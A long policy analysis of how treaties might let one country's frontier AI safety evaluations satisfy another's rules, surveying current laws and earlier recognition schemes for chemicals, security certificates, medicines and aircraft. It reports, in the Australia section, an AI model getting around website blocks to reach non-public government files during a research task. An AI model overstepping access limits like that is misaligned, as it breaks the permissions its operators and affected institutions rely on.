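A film treaty is useful only because each country already favours its own films. A treaty on AI evaluations would likewise be useful only if the receiving country already had a rule that a foreign test could satisfy. Few countries have such a rule as of December 2026. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, South Korea requires them to assess the risks, and Australia plans to require independent evaluation. Neither the US federal government nor the British government requires testing.

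### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for roughly what other laws call frontier models. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55*, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out the main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

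Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what score would show that a model is too dangerous. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as another, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. Their access can include the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and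 a version with the fewest safeguards.

None of the criteria in that summary concerns nationality. A signatory could therefore probably use UK AISI or an American non-profit as its outside evaluator, and the foreign evaluation would count toward a European requirement without any treaty. But the developer would have to arrange this, and the AI Office could still judge the work inadequate.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, so it may be hard to tell what counts as adequate. They also find that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Suppose one team can only send questions to the finished product, while another tests a version that never refuses. The first team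 might report that the model gives no help with a cyberattack when it has only found that the safeguards work. To compare the two reports, the AI Office would need to know what access each team had.

Developers that sign the Code also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, whereas film co-producers need a certificate before they can claim any benefits.

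The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a developer can instead comply with a European harmonised standard, once there is one, or show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so this last option may matter in practice.

Suppose a developer that has not signed the EU's code of practice gives its model to UK AISI, which tests whether the model can break into a company's network. The developer could submit the British report to the Commission as part of its evidence. Article 55 neither obliges the Commission to accept the report nor prevents it from doing so. Officials would have to judge whether the test was good enough, and a report on hacking would not cover other systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. If the Commission accepted the report, it would be relying on foreign work but still making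 the decision itself.

### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient. The office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Before requesting access, it can discuss internal testing and safeguards with the developer.

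A good foreign evaluation could make a test on the first ground unnecessary by giving the AI Office enough information. On the second ground, the AI Office can investigate regardless of how much testing others have done.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and as much access to the model as the developer's own staff have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which could stop the company from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them.

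The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, either from the scientific panel or through a public call. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know a model best. For example, if OpenAI hired a testing firm in March to satisfy the Code, that contract would count against the firm if the Commission needed an expert on the same model in September. A foreign evaluation that is independent enough to meet the developer's obligations may therefore not be independent enough for the Commission.

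According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can act on the results by requesting that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it sees a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and finds that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

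According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could begin using these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to know how much weight the AI Office will give to foreign tests.

### Article 39 and its limits

The AI Act provides for treaties on testing, but only for high-risk AI systems, not frontier models. The high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, such as some biometric systems. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess them. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a body in a non-EU country can also assess these systems if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or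 ensures an equivalent level of compliance.

If the EU signed such an agreement with Canada, a laboratory in Toronto could assess a high-risk system for sale in Europe. The laboratory would apply the EU's rules, so the EU would accept a Canadian assessor without accepting Canadian law. A Canadian manufacturer could then have its system assessed near home.

Recital 127, in the Act's preamble, bases the recognition of foreign assessment results on the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 39*). Under the same recital, the Commission should "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries" (Springlex, 2024).

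Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent and does not use notified bodies or certificates. The Toronto laboratory could therefore certify a high-risk system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself. The EU could still agree to recognise foreign evaluations of general-purpose models, but it would need a different legal basis.

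### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes how it works. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. Agencies test the model on classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

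The 30 days are a maximum, and the developer does not have to wait for the evaluators to finish. The order gives the government no power to approve, change or block a model. Companies may still have a commercial reason to take part, because a government test could reassure banks, hospitals and defence contractors. But the review is voluntary, so it creates no requirement that a British or European test could satisfy.

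The classified benchmarks would also make it hard to use American results abroad. A foreign authority might learn whether a model had crossed the threshold without learning what the threshold was or how close the model's score was to it.

In September, six companies agreed to a separate accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted deadlines for its four commitments. By 31 December 2026, each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

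The accord is voluntary too. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The deadlines also do not specify what an auditor must do. One auditor might test a model for dangerous abilities, while another might only check that the company follows its own procedures. If the companies hire auditors who test for dangerous abilities and publish the results, foreign regulators could have a useful new source of evidence.

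### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have binding laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Under this approach, which they call "trust but verify", companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

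California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore be subject to the EU's rules on systemic risk without being a frontier model in California. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The state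 does not have to approve a model before release.

A developer could mention a test by UK AISI or the EU's AI Office in the report that California requires it to publish. The law does not require an outside test, however, so the foreign test would add to the report without replacing anything in it.

SB 53 contains a kind of recognition clause, but it covers only incident reports. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. California treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rule while it does so, and as violating state law if it fails to.

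The clause could be a useful precedent for a treaty because the state accepts another government's rule without giving up enforcement. But it does not apply to foreign governments or cover evaluations. Even a mandatory federal test would not replace a developer's California risk assessment under the clause.

New York's law is newer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that it would take effect in January 2027 and require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A company that operates in both states could therefore face two deadlines for the same incident, even though the laws are similar.

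### Australia's plan for independent evaluation

Australia wants to go further than the American states. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports. A new regulator would enforce the rule and could impose significant penalties.

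The plan followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. The government said the model had obtained no personal details. The incident helps explain why ministers want compulsory reporting as well as testing.

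Under six duties proposed in Australia, frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with standards as the technology changes, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The government has not set a date for the bill or published the size of the penalties, and it plans further consultation.

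Much of what matters for recognition is therefore still open. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the evaluation as third-party and reports that the regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. It is unclear whether the institute would do the tests, whether companies could choose their own evaluators, or whether a test must come before release. The institute has already begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department, and belongs to the international network of government testing bodies.

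If Australian law let companies choose any qualified evaluator, a British or American one might qualify without a treaty. If it required an evaluator approved by the Australian regulator, foreign evaluators would need a way to get that approval. Parliament could include a process for this in the original law, which would be easier than adding it later.

### Britain's resistance to a legal duty

Britain has a respected testing body, UK AISI, but no law on frontier models. UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that their cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if UK AISI considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack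 of legal powers to access models, verify developers' safety claims and halt a release.

The government does not want to fill these gaps with a legal duty to test. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. They have some reason to worry, since Washington had earlier asked developers to withhold new models from the institute before release.

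Ministers had sounded more open in September, when Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Reynolds's comments make compulsory testing look unlikely for now, although the government has not ruled out all new protections.

Others in the British state disagree. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants developers to give independent researchers access before release as a normal part of developing AI. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and noted that the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI while UK AISI gets £80 million. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

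Reynolds's concern about access is reasonable, but the claim that no single country could act looks too strong. The EU already imposes binding duties on developers, and Australia, a smaller market than Britain, plans to introduce its own. If developers stay in Australia after its law takes effect, the British argument will be weaker.

Recognition could also make a British requirement for independent evaluation less burdensome. If Britain accepted a good evaluation from another country, a developer might not need another test and would have less reason to delay its British release. Developers might still object to the legal penalties, or to giving a British regulator power over their products.

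### China and South Korea

China requires many AI services to be assessed before they reach the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the authorities can stop a public launch by not accepting the registration. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

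The assessment mainly covers what the model writes. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), issued by a Chinese standards committee, required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample had to be acceptable. The risks to test for included discrimination, breaches of commercial confidentiality, and content that went against "core socialist values". Providers could do the assessment themselves or hire an outside body.

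A British test of hacking ability would provide almost no evidence of whether a model meets China's requirements for what it may say. A model could prove harmless in the British test but fail in China because of its answers about Chinese politics. Britain and China might be able to share tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but neither is likely to accept the other's overall judgement of what a model may say.

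South Korea's rules are closer to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the company does not need a licence to release a model. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

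Korean companies and their foreign competitors do this assessment themselves, so they could include a foreign government's test as evidence. As in the EU, the domestic authority would then decide how much weight to give the test.

Most other countries have even less in place. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. They found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI or for reporting incidents. A country may therefore have a ministry responsible for AI and a national strategy, but no requirement that a safety evaluation done abroad could meet.

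### Proposals for mandatory testing

More countries may soon require tests. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the group included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The group also wants governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and consider a new international body that could verify compliance.

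The statement supports giving countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. Many of them could not afford their own testing institute, so they would have to rely on other countries' evaluations. Common standards would make that easier, but the statement is not binding, and the signatories would still have to agree on whose tests to trust.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories would impose the duty mainly on foreign companies. They could make compliance a condition of selling in their markets, but evaluators would need the developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

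The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is pursuing a separate agreement, the Manchester Compact, through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter, he wants it to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. The government prefers this to a British law on testing, but an international agreement may have little effect without national laws to enforce it.

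In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier developers, place evaluators inside their offices and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let a leading company shape the rules in its own favour.

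The plan would create an American requirement where none exists, but it would also make duplicate evaluations harder to carry out. A company could host one or two resident teams of evaluators, but probably not one from every country where it sells its model. Other governments would then have a stronger reason to use American findings, and American officials would have to decide how much to share.

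Democrats take control of Congress in January and are preparing bills on AI testing, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. The bills would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in both houses to override a veto.

### Where a foreign evaluation could count

The table covers the main rules as of December 2026. The California row represents the three states with similar laws, and the Australia row describes a plan.

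| Jurisdiction | What must be tested, and when | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can block release | Could outside work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risks, before release and afterwards | The developer, with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can also test | AI Office | The Commission, in urgent cases; it can also seek withdrawal or recall | Yes, as evidence |
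| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; voluntary tests of hacking ability before wider sharing | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Nobody under the June order | There is no requirement to satisfy |
| California | No set test; large developers publish catastrophic risk assessments at release | The developer, with outside evaluators if it wishes | The public; the state also gets summaries on internal use | No approval needed | It can inform the developer's disclosures |
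| Australia (planned) | Frontier models; timing undecided | Independent evaluators | Undecided | Undecided; the regulator could impose penalties | Undecided |
| UK | Nothing compulsory | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | UK AISI, which publishes some findings | Nobody under a frontier AI law | There is no requirement to satisfy |
| China | Mainly the content of public services, before launch | The provider or an outside body | Chinese regulators | Chinese regulators | Yes, if it applies Chinese standards |
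| South Korea | Risks of the largest systems, throughout their life | The developer | Science ministry | No licence needed; the ministry can order a company to stop a violation | Probably, as evidence |

The EU has the clearest requirement that recognition could satisfy. A treaty could establish that an evaluation by UK AISI, done with a specified level of access, meets the Code's call for outside assessment of the risks that the evaluation covers. Developers can already submit such an evaluation, but with a treaty they would know in advance that the AI Office would accept it. The treaty would not need to limit the Commission's power to investigate or withdraw a model.

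South Korea could make a similar promise about part of its risk assessment. Australia may offer the best opportunity because it intends to require independent evaluation and has not yet written the law. China also requires testing, but for such different purposes that foreign results could replace little of it. A treaty could not remove California's requirement that developers publish their own assessments.

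Britain and the federal government could supply evaluations to these countries, but they have no compulsory tests to waive in return. A treaty between the two could help their institutes share work but would not relieve developers of any legal duty. A treaty between Britain and the EU would relieve developers of duties only in the EU, unless Britain introduced a requirement.

Of these governments, only China's requires approval before a frontier model is released, so there is usually no foreign release decision to recognise. There is also no general certificate for frontier models. For now, a treaty would mostly have to cover test data and written assessments.

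## How other treaties let one country's tests count in another

Since 1981, a group of governments has had to accept one another's test data on chemicals. Similar arrangements exist for computer security, medicines factories and aircraft, and they differ mainly in how much the receiving country still decides for itself. Chemical regulators accept foreign data but draw their own conclusions, while aviation regulators accept most of another country's finding that a design is safe to fly.

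### Chemicals: accepting test data

A company that wants to sell a new weedkiller in Germany, Japan and the United States has to show all three governments how the product affects animals, soil and water. It can usually do each test just once, because all three belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), members must accept test data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice.

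The test guidelines are a collection of more than 160 agreed methods, which the OECD amends almost every year. The principles of good laboratory practice govern how a laboratory works, whichever test it is running. One study director is responsible for the whole study, and quality-assurance staff who do not work on it check that the laboratory follows the principles. The laboratory must archive its original records so that an inspector can audit the study long afterwards.

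A government that receives such a study cannot ask the company to repeat it (OECD, 2015). But it can interpret the results itself, demand other tests if the evidence conflicts or leaves gaps, and refuse the product. Suppose a laboratory in Osaka finds that the weedkiller damages rats' livers at a certain dose. Germany and the United States must both accept the study, but Germany could ban the product while the United States lets farmers spray it in protective clothing. Each country also decides which tests it requires. The system does not cover studies on people.

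In the 1970s, some governments discovered that laboratories had sent them fraudulent safety studies. The German institute for risk assessment (BfR)'s *Over 35 years of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026) traces the Good Laboratory Practice rules partly to such cases in the United States. In 1989 the OECD also required members to inspect laboratories and audit studies. According to the Government of Canada, it limited the duty to accept data to countries that set up an authority to carry out these checks.

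Each country's authority inspects the laboratories in that country, and officials from other countries check the authority. Normally every ten years, two or three of these officials visit and watch a full inspection. An American regulator can use a study from Hyderabad without inspecting the laboratory, because officials from other countries have watched the Indian inspectors at work.

Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer must accept the other countries' data while it builds an inspection programme, but they do not have to accept its data until the programme passes an OECD evaluation. Seven countries, including India and Brazil, have completed this process, according to the OECD. Acceptance also depends on the type of product. If a country inspects only laboratories that test industrial chemicals, the others can refuse its pesticide studies.

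The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings from its chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year, nearly all of it from avoiding repeated tests. Pesticides account for about €207 million. The OECD found that companies launched about 11 new pesticides a year and spent €21.5 million testing each one, or €236.5 million a year. It assumed that they sold each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions and that, without mutual acceptance of test data, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would refuse 35% of the data. Repeating those tests would cost 2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million, or about €207 million a year.

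The 35% is an estimate from surveys of industry, which benefits from the system. The OECD calls it conservative, because regulators would probably refuse more data if laboratories used unfamiliar methods. If they refused only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, which is still seven times what the whole programme costs to run. The OECD also estimates that mutual acceptance spares about 22,800 laboratory animals a year for new industrial chemicals alone.

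These savings depend on honest laboratories. In May 2023, a reviewer at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noticed two suspicious studies from Palamur Biosciences, a laboratory in Telangana, India. The EPA (2024) reports that it raised the matter through the OECD system, which led to a request for an inspection of the laboratory and an audit of 58 studies. Indian inspectors visited in July and confirmed that most of the 58 contained falsified data. The EPA stopped accepting Palamur's work. One company had to replace studies in its pending applications, and four others had already registered products using Palamur's data.

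Palamur had carried out the 58 studies between January 2020 and July 2023. In 2022, foreign officials evaluated India's inspection programme, one of seven they visited that year, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*. They were assessing the inspectors and may have had no reason to visit Palamur. An American official discovered the fraud by reading two of the studies closely. She could do this only because the system passes on the studies themselves. A certificate of safety would have given the EPA little to examine.

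Regulators were slow to respond. The EPA learned in September 2023 that India had declared the laboratory non-compliant, but did not announce until May 2024 that it was refusing the data, after months of checking which products were affected. Canada followed in June. The two Canadian products that relied on Palamur's studies stayed on the market after their makers supplied replacement data, according to Health Canada's *The Pest Management Regulatory Agency is now accepting pesticide registration data* (2025).

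By February 2025, both countries were accepting studies that Palamur had begun since October 2024, because Indian inspectors had verified its corrections. A month earlier, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected Palamur and found widespread non-compliance in safety studies for medical devices. Medical Dialogues' *Palamur Biosciences Faces USFDA Warning for Multiple GLP Compliance Failures* reports that this led to a formal warning. The FDA may have been looking at older studies, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Still, they leave some doubt about how far other countries should rely on local inspectors to confirm that a laboratory has corrected its problems.

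Regulators also have to decide how much evidence of fraud justifies refusing data. In 2020 the German press reported that a laboratory called LPT might have manipulated results. Some of its studies were part of an earlier European assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. The officials then reassessing glyphosate said they would reject LPT's studies if anyone proved fraud or raised serious doubts about the laboratory's reliability, but so far there was only a suspicion (Ctgb, the Dutch pesticide authority, *AGG about fraud suspicion*, 2020). BfR commented at the time that falsification under these rules takes "high effort and criminal energy" (*Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice*), but Palamur falsified data in dozens of studies.

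### Computer security: accepting a certificate

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement is the closest existing system to a treaty on AI evaluations. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Under the arrangement, each member accepts the others' certificates for commercial products. As with AI models, the product is largely software, evaluators look for weaknesses an attacker could use, and an update can make the result out of date.

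In July 2025 the arrangement had 35 member countries, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. In the United States, independent laboratories do the testing. An office of the National Security Agency then checks their results and issues the certificate that other members recognize.

The maker of a product usually first writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against which threats. Evaluators then check these claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At EAL1 they do little more than confirm that the product works as described. At EAL4 they also examine its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 the maker has to support the design with mathematical proof.

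A higher level means that evaluators have verified the maker's claims more thoroughly. Common Criteria India, the country's certification scheme, warns that it does not necessarily mean better security. Suppose one firewall maker claims only that its product blocks traffic from listed addresses, and gets an EAL4 certificate. A competitor claims that its firewall also resists tampering and keeps reliable logs, and gets EAL2. A buyer who compared only the levels would choose the first firewall, even though its maker claims less for it.

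A protection profile reduces this problem by setting security requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls. Evaluators then check each firewall against the same list instead of against its maker's own claims.

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4, whether or not the product followed a shared profile. They decided to change this in September 2012. In the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all of them agreed that profiles written jointly by governments, makers and laboratories would help produce "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". The Japanese version, *ビジョンステートメント*, adds that the committee wanted to raise the security of ordinary commercial products without making them much more expensive or slower to reach the market, and wanted recognition to rest on a level that every member could achieve.

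The new arrangement came into effect in September 2014. Members now recognise a certificate if the product follows one of the joint profiles, which can include checks from levels up to EAL4. Without a joint profile, they recognise checks only up to EAL2, plus an optional check on how the maker fixes flaws. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity authority BSI, adds that members still recognise certificates issued under the old rules.

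A firewall maker with a new EAL4 certificate and no joint profile therefore lost part of what it had paid for. Two countries objected to the limit in 2012, though the published statement does not name them or give their reasons. The limit seems justified, because evaluators use more judgement at the higher levels, and two laboratories are more likely to reach different results without a detailed agreement on what to check.

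Joint profiles were slow to appear. A year after the decision, atsec (2013), a company that runs testing laboratories, counted 119 protection profiles on the arrangement's website, none of them joint. It blamed the members for never having specified what technical skills laboratories and certification bodies needed, or how to supervise them closely enough to make results comparable. A testing company may have its own reasons to dislike the reform, but the criticism is hard to dismiss, because a shared list of requirements does not help much if one laboratory spends a week looking for vulnerabilities and another spends a month.

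Members check one another to some extent. Before a country can issue certificates that the others recognise, experts from other members assess its certification body and follow its work on a real product. They repeat the assessment periodically. Countries can also join just to recognise other members' certificates, without issuing their own. Cyprus joined in July 2025 as one of these "certificate consuming" participants, according to its Digital Security Authority.

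Article 3 of the arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. The article explicitly includes products that protect classified information. The American government could therefore accept a Dutch certificate for a firewall in a national park office but refuse it for the same firewall at an air force base. The arrangement is also not legally binding, and a certificate does not oblige anyone to buy the product.

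The exception does limited damage in this field because most firewalls don't protect secret information. It would matter more for frontier models, because governments test whether these models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and could plausibly call much of that work a matter of national security.

Some European countries wanted broader recognition than the wider membership of more than thirty countries would accept. Under a separate agreement, they continued to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4, and at higher levels for smart cards and some other hardware, where their laboratories had long experience. They could extend recognition further because they were a small group with similar skills.

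The OECD has estimated the savings from its arrangement for chemicals, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for the Common Criteria arrangement. Its growth suggests that governments find it useful, but a country like Cyprus gives up little by joining.

### Medicines and equipment: accepting foreign inspectors

In 1998 the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement covering six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and pharmaceutical manufacturing. It did not require either side to change its product rules. A laboratory in Ohio could test a radio against European rules, and a laboratory in Bavaria could test one against American rules, so manufacturers could use a laboratory near home. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows the same kind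 of arrangement for high-risk AI systems.

The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility. Laboratories in these fields measure physical quantities, such as signal strength, with instruments they can calibrate against a common reference, so a device that emitted too much interference in Munich would also do so in Ohio. The Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, was also used to relying on private laboratories.

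The agreement failed for electrical safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, requires independent laboratories to test many electrical products used at work, and it approves those laboratories itself. It was unwilling to accept a European government's assurance that a laboratory was competent. European laboratories could apply for approval in the same way as American ones, but they could already do so without the agreement. American manufacturers had little need of the agreement because the EU let makers of most electrical goods declare their own products safe.

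The annexes on medical devices and medicines factories gave regulators three years to assess one another before recognition began. The FDA did not finish assessing EU member countries' inspectorates in that time, and recognition of medicines inspections never took effect. The annex on medical devices never became fully operational either.

Trade officials wanted to remove the cost of duplicate inspections, but the FDA would have to answer to Congress if a badly run factory in Europe sent contaminated pills to American patients, so it had no reason to hurry. All the work also had a single deadline, although each EU country had its own inspectorate, and some were much larger and more experienced than others.

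A second attempt at the medicines annex succeeded. In 2012 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to rely on inspections by foreign authorities that it had found capable. From 2014, FDA staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another, which let them judge the auditors as well as the agency under review. The United States and the EU signed a revised annex in 2017. That November, the FDA began to rely on the inspectorates of eight countries, including France, Italy and Britain. It added others as it assessed them, and by July 2019 it had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU.

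If a factory in Cork makes tablets for both Europe and the United States, the FDA can use the Irish inspectors' report instead of sending its own team. European importers also no longer retest each batch of most medicines from the United States. But the FDA still decides whether to approve the medicine, and the Irish report covers only whether the factory is well run.

The revised annex left out human blood, organs and tissues, and postponed a decision on vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Either side can still inspect a factory on the other's territory if it has a reason, and can stop relying on an inspectorate whose standards fall.

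The FDA took 21 years from the original signature to recognise every EU inspectorate, but less than two of those years passed between the first eight and the last. Most of the delay came before anyone had seriously examined the inspectors. By recognising each country as it passed, the FDA also avoided the risk in the 1998 timetable that the slowest assessment could hold up everyone.

### Aircraft: accepting most of a decision

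An aviation authority approves the design of a new airliner by issuing a type certificate. The authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the certification work, which can take years, and authorities elsewhere then validate the certificate. Under an agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on features of an American design that are new, unusual or subject to different European rules. It relies on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the rest.

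EASA issues its own approval, but in practice it accepts most of the American judgement that the aircraft is safe, which is close to recognising a foreign release decision. Without such an arrangement, dozens of authorities would each have to repeat years of engineering work, and most do not have the staff to do it.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so a false reading could cause a much steeper dive.

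The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. It has long done this because no regulator has enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But FAA officials never got a full picture of the final version of MCAS. A review by ten aviation authorities, including those of China, Canada and the EU, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were therefore relying on Boeing's own assessment of MCAS.

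In October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. All 189 people on board died. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to such a failure, and EASA adopted the same instruction. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX in Europe and the United States.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. This time other countries acted before the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Britain, the EU, Singapore and Australia closed their airspace to it or suspended its flights on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada acted, and cited new evidence from satellite data and the crash site.

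The agreement with the EU allowed this, because it lets each side take immediate safety measures. Nearly 400 of the aircraft were in service at the time, fewer than 80 of them with American airlines. Most passengers on the 737 MAX were therefore flying with non-American airlines, and their safety had depended on an American approval that foreign authorities had only partly examined.

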